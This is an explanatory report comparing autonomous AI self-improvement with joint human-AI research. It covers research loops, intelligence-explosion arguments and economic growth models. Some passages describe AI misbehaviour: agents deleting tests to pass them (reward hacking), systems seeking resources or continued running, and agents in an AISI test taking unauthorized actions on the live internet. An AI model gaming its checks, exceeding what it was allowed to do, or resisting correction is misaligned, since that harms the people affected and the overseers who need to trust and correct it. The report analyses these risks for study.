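# Autonomous AI self-improvement or human-AI research: which finds new paradigms faster, and which is safer

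## What self-improvement, the research loop and a paradigm shift are

AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI on their own would find the next basic change in method sooner than people and AI systems working together. They also disagree about which approach is less likely to produce systems that do serious harm.

AI companies already use their own systems to build the next ones, and both arrangements extend this practice, which is usually called AI R&D automation. In November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI, described how people and AI agents currently divide the work. Agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still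 set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The dispute is over that remaining human part. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that removing people is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) repeated that judgment. Weston and Foerster want AI built to do research jointly with people, which they call co-improvement. They also observe that the leading laboratories are "clearly aiming to develop self-improving AI".

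### The research loop

Suppose a team has a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text) that makes too many mistakes in long calculations. An ordinary experiment on this problem has five steps.

1. **Choosing a problem.** The team studies the model's failures and decides that this one deserves time and computing power ahead of the others.
2. **Proposing an idea.** Someone suggests that the model write out many worked solutions, that the team keep only those with the right answer, and that the model then train on what is left. This is roughly a real method called STaR, one of many that Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe.
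3. **Running experiments.** The team trains one small copy of the model on the filtered solutions and a second copy, with the same computing power, on ordinary material. The computing power that goes into such trials is experiment compute, as distinct from the much larger amount that trains the final model.
4. **Judging the results.** Both copies attempt problems that neither met in training. The team asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and whether the first copy calculates better or has only picked up a trick that suits the test.
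5. **Adopting what works.** If the gain holds up, the method goes into the recipe for the next full-sized model, whose failures give the team its next problem.

The first two steps and the harder part of the fourth draw on what researchers call taste, the skill of judging which problems and ideas are worth the time and compute. The third step is mostly programming and waiting.

An AI system has already run much of this loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled the later stage of training for a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public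 leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal test score kept reaching new highs while the external score did not change. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. Many people would have expected this part of step four to need a human. Step one still depended on people, who had fixed the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

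### Degrees of human involvement

Chen, Wang and Qu sort self-improving systems by who checks an improvement before it takes effect:

- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change.
- **Human on the loop:** an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, judges the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment.
- **Closed loop:** the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review.

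Nearly all the work in the survey belongs to the middle group. The count reflects published research better than the industry as a whole, because the most advanced work happens inside companies and the survey could include only what those companies chose to publish.

The scale records only who reviews a change, not who sets the goal. A-Evolve-Training ran as a closed loop, but people chose its goal, so it was not fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems choose, test and adopt improvements without any human researcher taking part. Co-improvement requires much more than human review. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to work together at every step, from picking the problem to analyzing the errors. A manager who approves a finished model and a scientist who helps think of the method are both "humans in the process", but evidence about how useful one is has little bearing on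 the other.

### Improving and recursively improving

A system can get better many times over without getting any better at improving. Liu and colleagues separate the two by giving a name, the improver, to whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. In slightly simplified notation, one round of improvement is

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k, \Phi_k)$$

where $X_k$ is the thing under improvement at version $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on it, and $I_k$ is the improver. If $I$ stays the same from round to round, $X$ may still rise for a long time. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that $I$ rise too, so that each gain makes the system better at producing the next one.

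The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in 2015, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Plain self-modification changes a system's code but may not improve it. Weak RSI raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the system's ability to improve itself. The model in the arithmetic example gets better at arithmetic, which does little for its ability to pick the next experiment. A model that gets better at programming is a more interesting case, because much of running experiments is programming.

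It is hard to tell whether an improver has itself become better or has only produced a better model. Suppose version 1 of an improver raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and version 2 then raises it from 50 to 62. Version 2 started from a stronger model, which may explain its larger gain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test, in which both improvers get the same starting system and the same budget, and their results are compared. Of the 26 studies it found that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, usually a favorable one, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start on a matched budget. Most published claims of recursion therefore rest on evidence that the product improved, which leaves them unproven but doesn't show they are false. A still stronger claim, that the gains in the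 improver themselves grow over time, would need a series of swap tests with widening results.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to the effort to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. After seventy years, researchers have produced many of the components but no living thing. Improving parts of AI under human direction could likewise fall short of a process that sustains itself. This is only an analogy, but it illustrates the gap that the swap test tries to measure.

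AISI applies "recursive self-improvement" loosely to the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Full automation and recursion can each occur without the other. A fully automatic loop may level off if the system making the improvements stays fixed, while a better coding assistant can help its human developers build an even better one. The word "self" is also imprecise, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Improvement seldom consists of one program rewriting itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole system of AI research and development, which is usually the more sensible unit to consider.

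### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that such a process would run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good. The argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
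4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him, but Gizmodo includes it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains the reasoning between the third and fourth steps. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. The same is true of its successor and of each later machine, provided that each one does what it is capable of. Chalmers allows for "defeaters" that would stop this, namely disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention.

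The fourth step is the one in question. A machine able to design a better machine gives a sequence of improvements, and a sequence of improvements need not explode. If successive machines gain 10 points of ability, then 5, then 2.5, each is better than the last and the total gain never passes 20. Chalmers also describes a case that does explode, which concerns speed. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the sum

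$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

puts any number of doublings inside four years, until physical limits intervene. But this series assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each needs twice as much as the one before, the faster designers only keep pace, and a doubling arrives every two years as it always did. So whether better designers set off an explosion depends on how their gains compare with the rising difficulty of the work and the delays in it, and Good's premises are silent about that.

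### Normal science, revolutions and "paradigms" in AI

Diminishing returns within one method are common in science, and a field can escape them by changing the method. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave the classic account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn argued that scientists mostly do "normal science", in which they solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, without questioning its assumptions. The paradigm defines what the problems are and what a solution looks like. Results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, and eventually a new framework that can accommodate them replaces the old one, along with some of its problems and standards. Kuhn called this a revolution, and it is popularly known as a "paradigm shift".

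AI researchers use the phrase for smaller events. Weston and Foerster give four examples, each a pairing of new data with a new method:

- ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with the neural network AlexNet;
- text from the web with ever larger transformers, the type of network behind today's language models;
- examples of instructions and how to follow them, with training on human preferences between answers;
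- problems with checkable solutions, with training that rewards a model for getting them right.

None of these overturned a theory of nature, and AlexNet became known through an existing competition, judged by existing standards. Chen, Wang and Qu use "paradigm" for even smaller changes. They describe two "paradigm arrivals" within the period of their survey. One is a training technique, on-policy self-distillation, which was the subject of 56 papers but had not existed as a separate line of work eighteen months earlier.

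In this report, "paradigm shift" means a change to a new method that later work builds on and that nobody could have reached by tuning the old one. Tuning means changing whatever the old method already leaves open, such as the size of the network, the mixture of data or the learning rate. A looser definition that counted every popular technique would settle the dispute trivially, because AI agents will find dozens of those. Counting only Kuhnian revolutions would be too strict, since the field of AI may never have had one.

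AlexNet passes because most image recognition before it relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand, and adjusting those features could not produce a network that learns its own. The transformer also passes, since it replaced the structure of earlier language networks. A transformer ten times larger than the last fails the second condition, however impressive the result. Self-distillation meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is debatable, because it recombines existing training techniques.

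A method that an AI agent found last month cannot pass this test yet, because later work needs time to appear. The practice is so recent that the lack of a confirmed example is weak evidence that agents cannot produce one. The second condition also requires judging what tuning might have achieved, and informed people will sometimes disagree.

### Alignment and alignment risk

The dispute over which approach is safer is about alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system until it scores well on a measure of success they have chosen, rather than writing out its behavior rule by rule, and what it ends up pursuing can differ from what they had in mind. A common small failure is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For instance, a programming agent told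 to make all the tests pass might delete the tests.

Alignment risk is the risk of serious harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. Having more resources or continuing to run can help with many goals, so a capable system might seek either one even to complete an ordinary task. Whether it does depends on the system and its constraints. Misuse is a separate danger, since a system that carries out a criminal's instructions is doing what its user intended.

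AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the live internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so this rate doesn't indicate how often such actions happen in ordinary use. But the test shows that when a system does something its developers didn't ask for, the effects can reach outside the laboratory.

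Speed and safety are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. Joint research by people and AI might be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement, as Weston and Foerster hold. It might be safer but slower, and then someone has to decide how much delay the added safety is worth. It might be faster but less safe, if human insight led to a powerful new method before anyone knew how to control it. Or it might be slower and less safe, if human reviewers delayed the work, including the safety work, and still missed serious faults.

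The questions are connected in one way, because speed can affect safety. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what systems can do and test their safeguards. An arrangement with less risk per experiment could therefore carry more risk per year if it ran experiments quickly enough.

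## The argument that human researchers make progress faster and safer

Weston and Foerster, of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, published their case for joint human-AI research in December 2025. Both had already helped build systems that work without people. Weston co-wrote papers on language models that set their own tasks and grade their own answers. Foerster co-wrote the first paper on the AI Scientist, a system meant to carry a research project from idea to finished paper alone. They object specifically to the goal of removing people from AI research as quickly as possible.

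### The speed claim

Arranged as premises and a conclusion, their argument about speed is as follows.

1. The notable paradigm shifts in AI paired new training data with a new method.
2. Human researchers found each pairing through long effort, with many small results, wrong directions and dead ends on the way.
3. Anything that makes researchers better at research shortens this search.
4. People and AI systems are currently good at quite different things, and collaboration can combine their strengths.
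5. AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself without people.
6. AI systems will get better at collaborating on research if developers train them for it, just as they got better at programming.
7. Therefore, people working with AI built for collaboration will find the missing paradigms sooner than AI systems will find them alone.

Much of this list favors neither arrangement, since an automated laboratory that worked well would also shorten the search. The comparison depends on two claims about the present, that people and AI have complementary skills and that AI is still immature.

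### Four past paradigm shifts

The first of the four examples pairs ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs from 2009, with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. A network of AlexNet's size has so many parameters that it needs a very large number of labeled photographs to train on, and most earlier collections were too small.

The second example pairs web text with the transformer, introduced in 2017. For each word in a passage, a transformer computes how much every other word matters to it, and in training it can do this for all the words at once. Web text suits it because the model learns by predicting the next word, which is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers could therefore keep adding text and parameters, and the models kept improving.

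A model with only this training continues text rather than following instructions, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the third example. People write good answers to sample instructions, and the model trains on them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

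The fourth example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model works on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Training then makes reasoning that ended in a correct answer more likely, without anyone having to grade the reasoning itself.

The dates of the papers that Weston and Foerster cite for these cases indicate how long the pairings took. AlexNet came three years after ImageNet. A method for learning from human preferences appeared in 2017, and the paper they cite for its use in instruction following appeared in 2022. Two collections of checkable mathematics problems came out in 2021, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model they cite for RLVR, came out in 2025. These gaps fit their picture of a slow search, but some of the wait was probably for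 computing power, which they leave out of the pairing and which better collaboration would not have made available sooner.

### What Weston and Foerster would build

People already use AI in their research, but Weston and Foerster argue that today's models picked up their collaborative skills as a byproduct of general improvement. They want developers to target those skills directly, first by writing benchmarks that measure how well an AI system works with researchers, then by creating training data and methods that raise the scores. The skills they list cover the whole research process.

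| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Identifying problems | Find current failures, agree on goals and suggest unexplored directions |
| Creating benchmarks | Decide what a good test needs, then build and refine it |
| Inventing methods | Brainstorm architectures, algorithms, data and training recipes |
| Designing experiments | Plan the trials, including ones that remove a component to see what it contributed |
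| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out procedures with many steps |
| Evaluating results | Analyze successes and failures, with AI going through individual cases at scale |
| Safety and alignment | Develop methods, values and written principles for a model's behavior, and test them |
| Infrastructure | Design the software and settings, and make results easier to reproduce |
| Deployment | Put research to practical use and find out what further research it needs |
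| Communication | Draft papers and figures, and check that they are clear and correct |
| Group research | Collect the views of many people, structure their debates and look for consensus |
| Mutual improvement | Raise the abilities of both people and AI through all of this work |

The last row describes what they call "co-superintelligence", in which AI would extend what people can know and do, first in AI research and later in other fields. They distinguish their aim from that of systems like the AI Scientist. They want better research, and do not count more automatically written papers as progress toward it.

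Weston and thirteen colleagues began this work in *Aligning Autoresearch*. One of their methods trains a model to work with someone who doesn't state every requirement at the start. It turns a programming problem that has an automatic test into a conversation. A simulated user, modeled on records of real developers, reveals the requirements bit by bit, changes some of them or reports a bug. The model must produce a program that passes the original test.

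A 27-billion-parameter model solved 37.2% of problems in conversational form before this training and 50.6% after. Its score on problems stated all at once hardly changed, from 60.9% to 60.8%. Training on the source problems without the conversation raised the conversational score only to 38.0%. Working with a person therefore seems to be a partly separate skill that ordinary training can miss, which is good evidence for the premise that developers should target it.

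The evidence that such training saves people effort is weaker. On 109 tasks reconstructed from real programming sessions, the same model's success rate rose from 34.9% to 38.5%, but a measure of how much the simulated user had to correct it also rose, from 2.91 to 3.44. All of these users were simulated, and they wanted working software. A researcher who doesn't yet know what question to ask would be harder to simulate.

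The team also worked on scientific communication. When they asked language models to compare sections of published papers with AI-written replacements, the models preferred the AI versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models did the writing and judging. A developer who trained on those judgments would teach the model to write worse. The team instead searched for grading criteria that ranked the experts' sections higher, and trained a model on those criteria. In a small blind comparison on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. Existing papers supplied the expert standard, and nobody had to take part while the model trained.

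### Testing the speed claim

Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares joint research with autonomous research. Their historical cases don't show which would have been faster either. People found all four paradigms, but no autonomous systems were trying to find them at the time.

The dead ends could even favor automation. If finding a new paradigm takes thousands of failed attempts and each one needs little experiment compute, whoever can make the most attempts has the advantage, and AI agents can work in large numbers around the clock. If each attempt needs a lot of experiment compute, choosing well matters more, and a person with good research taste could save more time than many agents. The four examples don't show which situation AI research is in.

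Weston and Foerster's own account of the field also contains some evidence against the claim. At first, training adjusted only a model's parameters, and people determined the data, the objective and the code. Models have since taken over some of the work of creating data and judging answers. The field adopted these practices because they worked, and they are now standard in the most advanced systems. People designed them, so they are not examples of autonomous research, but they make it harder to assume that handing the next part of the process to models will slow progress.

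Another objection is that each advance takes more human effort as a field matures. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites economic research on how ideas get harder to find. An AI system that improves the research process itself might avoid this growing demand for human effort. Joint research still depends on human researchers, and the supply of good ones grows slowly. Better AI collaborators could make up for that by multiplying what each researcher gets done, but they would have to keep improving for as long as the problems kept getting harder.

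Weston's later work does include a comparison for one research activity, the creation of benchmarks. This is more relevant to paradigm shifts than it may sound, since ImageNet was a dataset before it was half of a breakthrough. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent built tests for other research agents over ten rounds. A second set of checks rejected tests that were broken or impossible, so a low score among the agents taking a test meant that it was hard and still fair. The team varied how much direction a person gave:

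- With no direction at all, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5, a model that took no part in building it, scored 98.0 out of 100. Such a test is nearly useless for telling strong models apart.
- With a single sentence about what to measure, Claude scored 83.1 on a test about replies to peer reviewers and 90.7 on a test about recognizing dead-end ideas.
- With detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources, the scores on those two subjects fell to 65.9 and 84.4.

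The unaided agent ran only once and picked its own subject, which may explain part of the difference. Each test also had just ten tasks. A third benchmark, about hidden bugs in training code, allowed a cleaner comparison. After the agent had worked for five rounds and stopped making progress, the team split the run in two. One branch got three instructions from a person about how to build the tasks, and the other continued without help. Muse Spark 1.1, which was also building the test, scored 64.2 on the guided version and 88.1 on the unguided one.

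Specific human advice improved the result, and vague advice helped much less. This supports the premise about complementary skills for the models of 2026. However, it doesn't measure speed, and the team expects the pattern to change as models get stronger.

### How long "not yet" lasts

The premise that AI is too immature to improve itself was still reasonable in late 2026. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) was "no". In one example from *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the core idea of a proposal by the AI Scientist system was very similar to one that a human team published in a physics journal, but the human team carried the idea out better. This is one case, but in it the system came closer to people in having the idea than in carrying it out. According to the same paper, such systems will mostly screen ideas for human researchers in the near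 term.

Meanwhile, AI can do a growing share of the work. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development on models. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request, under human supervision. The figure is self-reported and gives little indication of whether the tasks include choosing research directions. Still, it suggests that AI does more than help with code and drafts.

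Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and eventually in all of them by a large margin. If they are right, AI's immaturity and the complementary skills of humans and AI are temporary, and so is the speed advantage of joint research. The argument then depends on whether joint research finds a new paradigm before AI can do the whole job. They give no dates for either event. Investing in collaboration clearly makes sense if full automation is ten years away, but if it is two years away, new benchmarks and training methods for collaboration may barely be ready in time.

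### The safety claim

The safety argument has different premises, most of which do not depend on people being better than AI at any part of research.

1. An autonomous system pursues a goal that people specified beforehand, and the specification may leave out things that people need.
2. People who take part in every step of the research can steer it.
3. Joint research is more transparent to people than research that AI does alone.
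4. Capable AI collaborators can help to solve safety problems, including flaws in their own design.
5. Therefore, joint research is a safer way to reach superintelligence.

Weston and Foerster illustrate the first premise with the goal of "solving AI". That goal doesn't mention human welfare, so a system could achieve it as stated and still do great harm. People may also state goals badly in joint research, but they return to the choice of problem in every cycle of the research loop, so they can change the next round of work if the last one went in a direction they didn't want. This is the most convincing part of the safety argument, because it doesn't require anyone to write a perfect goal in advance.

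Some supporters of autonomy accept part of this reasoning. In an essay that Weston and Foerster discuss, the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton look forward to an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn mostly from their own actions and design their own experiments. Silver and Sutton concede that this leaves people fewer chances to intervene and therefore demands a great deal of trust.

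A chance to intervene improves safety only if people notice the problem and act on it, and the safety argument assumes that they usually will. Keeping people in the research loop also gives little protection against misuse, which Weston and Foerster name as one of the dangers of self-improving AI. Someone in the loop who wants to build something harmful can steer the research toward it.

The premise that AI can help with safety rests on optimism about greater capability. Weston and Foerster think jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, works because the model doesn't understand what is happening, so they expect a more capable model to be safer. They also suggest that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might make provably safe systems possible. Both may be true, but these benefits come from the AI's ability, so an autonomous AI researcher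 could in principle provide them too. The premise is therefore not in itself a reason to keep people involved. Greater capability could also produce a new paradigm before anyone has safety methods that work on it.

The transparency Weston and Foerster want includes publishing reproducible results so that people outside the laboratory can check them, with some limits where publication would create serious risks. They note that several industrial laboratories are becoming less open. A company could adopt joint research and keep all of it secret, but then only its own employees could steer it.

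### Where joint research is supposed to end

Weston and Foerster expect successful joint research to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, which is also the intended result of the autonomous route. They consider joint research safer because people would have more opportunities to guide the system while it was being built. But if people have not learned how to align such a system by the time it can continue without them, they face the same danger as on the autonomous route.

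Yet Weston and Foerster also want a world in which humans are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of science, the economy and all kinds of decisions. This may conflict with their forecast that AI will surpass people at everything. If "necessary" means that the work would go worse without people, both can be true only if AI can improve people fast enough for them to keep up. Weston and Foerster hope that AI will make people more capable, but they don't estimate how much more capable people could become.

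The other possibility is that people should remain necessary because they have the right to decide what happens to them. That position is consistent, and many people would agree with it, but it no longer supports the claim about speed. Once people add nothing to the quality of the research, waiting for their decisions slows it down, and a laboratory that keeps them involved accepts slower progress in exchange for safety or legitimacy. The argument that joint research is both faster and safer therefore applies only while people still improve the research.

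### Jack Clark's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the same month in *Import AI 437*, calling co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. Clark wrote that, with automated AI research apparently close, researchers were explaining how much saner it would be for people and AI to develop the technology together. Clark thought they were perhaps "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist".

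This is a prediction about what laboratories will do, and it mostly doesn't address the argument about speed and safety. Laboratories could reject joint research even if it were the better choice. Clark also gave few reasons for the prediction in the short reply.

In May 2026, Clark (2026) estimated in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark did not think AI could invent radical new ideas then, but considers such ideas rare in AI research, with the transformer as one of the few examples. In Clark's account, most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is already good at much of that. A system without much creativity could therefore still improve itself.

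Clark added that it would do so more slowly than a system capable of new insights. Weston and Foerster could accept this and argue that if people can still supply insights that AI cannot, adding people should make the research faster, at least until AI catches up. The disagreement is over whether laboratories will organize themselves around that advantage while it lasts. Weston and Foerster appeal to the AI community to adopt their goal, but propose no rule or agreement that would hold a company to it. Clark points to the money and plans behind automating AI research, including OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a startup that had just raised $500 million for that purpose.

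## How automated research could speed itself up

Companies that want to automate AI research see it first as a way to increase the supply of research labor. A person takes years to become a good researcher and then works perhaps eight hours a day. A company with a model that can do research can run as many copies as its chips allow, at any hour, and can replace them all at once with a better model. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center".

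Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Until now, more computing power has mainly let companies train larger models. With automation, it would also let them run more AI researchers, which would look for ways to train better models on the same chips. Those models would then be better researchers. Whether this loop would keep accelerating depends on how large the gain is at each step.

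### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a reason to think that human knowledge and judgment could hold such a system back, though they write mostly about how AI systems learn and don't discuss automating AI research as such. They argue that models trained on human writing are running out of useful material, and that no existing text contains discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that acts and observes the results can produce new data, which improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

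Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. If an expert rates an agent's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, and the agent trains on those ratings, it will learn to propose experiments the expert likes. It can't discover a good strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what actually happens. An agent looking for stronger materials would get its reward from measurements of strength. In AI research, the equivalent would be to run the experiment and measure the resulting model.

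Automated research can speed itself up best when results can be measured quickly and the measure is hard to game, as with formal proofs. The value of a new AI method, however, may become clear only after a large training run or years of later work. Silver and Sutton think the time needed for physical experiments may also put a "natural brake" on self-improvement. That delay applies to research on new chips but mostly not to research on algorithms.

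### OpenAI's targets

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the first target. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on research tasks that someone else has clearly specified, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

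By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI counted the hours that agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as three days of research output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

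An earlier case shows more clearly what the systems can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely specified request to carry out the later stage of Luna's training. Sol found suitable settings, chose the chips, launched the run and checked that it was working. An OpenAI employee later explained that most of the settings came from Sol's own training, and Sol had adapted them to the smaller model. The employee estimated that the job would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks without Sol. Sol therefore did skilled work on another AI system using an existing method.

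The 2028 target has become less clear. Heaven describes it as a full research system made up of many agents. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote only that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by 2028 "in tandem with our own researchers", which sounds closer to Weston and Foerster's co-improvement. The September announcement refers to an AI researcher working under human supervision and says that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. OpenAI could meet this target with people still in every part of the research loop.

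OpenAI also directs its research toward RSI for a competitive reason. Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but adds that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right collective choice.

### Anthropic's argument about incremental work

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay that Clark co-wrote, argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if people kept having the best ideas. The essay notes that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart". Most progress in between comes from the routine scaling and fixing that Clark also emphasized in *Import AI 455*, and Anthropic says Claude now excels at this work. The essay doesn't claim that Claude can find the next paradigm, and it calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose the right problems.

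In the essay, Anthropic asks what would follow if Claude never developed good research taste and people concentrated on "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting". The fraction is a share of all research work, so in this hypothetical case people set the directions and Claude does nearly everything else. The Decoder misread the phrase and reported that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, which would mean that Claude already makes more than 90% of them.

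Anthropic believes that even this case implies "compounding acceleration", but the acceleration can compound only if the human part of the work also speeds up or AI takes it over. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of research time and people do it no faster than before. If AI did the other 95% instantly, research would become at most 20 times faster, and its speed would then level off. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic discusses the law and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

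Anthropic has some evidence that AI judgment is improving. It chose 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. But on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing which paradigm to pursue.

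### The Jones model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, written $A$. Efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half as much compute doubles $A$. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

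$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{s}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves, and $L$ is the amount of research labor. The exponents are elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, 1% more labor produces roughly 0.5% more improvement per month. The exponent $s$ describes how past progress affects further progress. Earlier discoveries can provide tools for new ones, which raises $s$, but researchers may also have used up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

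To see whether progress accelerates, divide both sides by $A$. The percentage growth rate is then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{s-1}$$

If labor stays constant, this rate rises with $A$ only when $s$ is greater than 1. Economists have found values of $s$ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### Adding the loop through AI capability

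AI adds a second route from past progress to new progress. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, and the system then helps to find better algorithms. Let capability be $C = A^{c}$, with training compute fixed, and let capability raise the rate of discovery with elasticity $r$. Then

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{s}C^{r} = L^{\lambda}A^{s+rc}$$

A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by $c$ percent, which raises the rate of discovery by about $rc$ percent. The original effect of past ideas, $s$, adds to this. By the same reasoning as before, the growth rate rises with $A$ when

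$$s + rc > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration. Progress keeps speeding up even if human labor, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

Take $s = 0.4$ and $c = 0.8$. If $r = 0.5$, the sum is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, which is below the threshold. If AI helps research twice as much, so that $r = 1$, the sum is 1.2. In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1-(s+rc)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the next ones take:

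| Doubling of efficiency | Months when the sum is 0.8 | Months when the sum is 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 6.9 |

AI also helps in the slower case. Without it, the sum would be only 0.4, and each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the last. So AI can greatly speed up research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

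In the faster case, the waiting times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into about 93 months. Good expected this kind of explosion, but it follows only if the elasticities stay constant. They would probably fall as some other input ran short.

### Where the 15% and 9% figures come from

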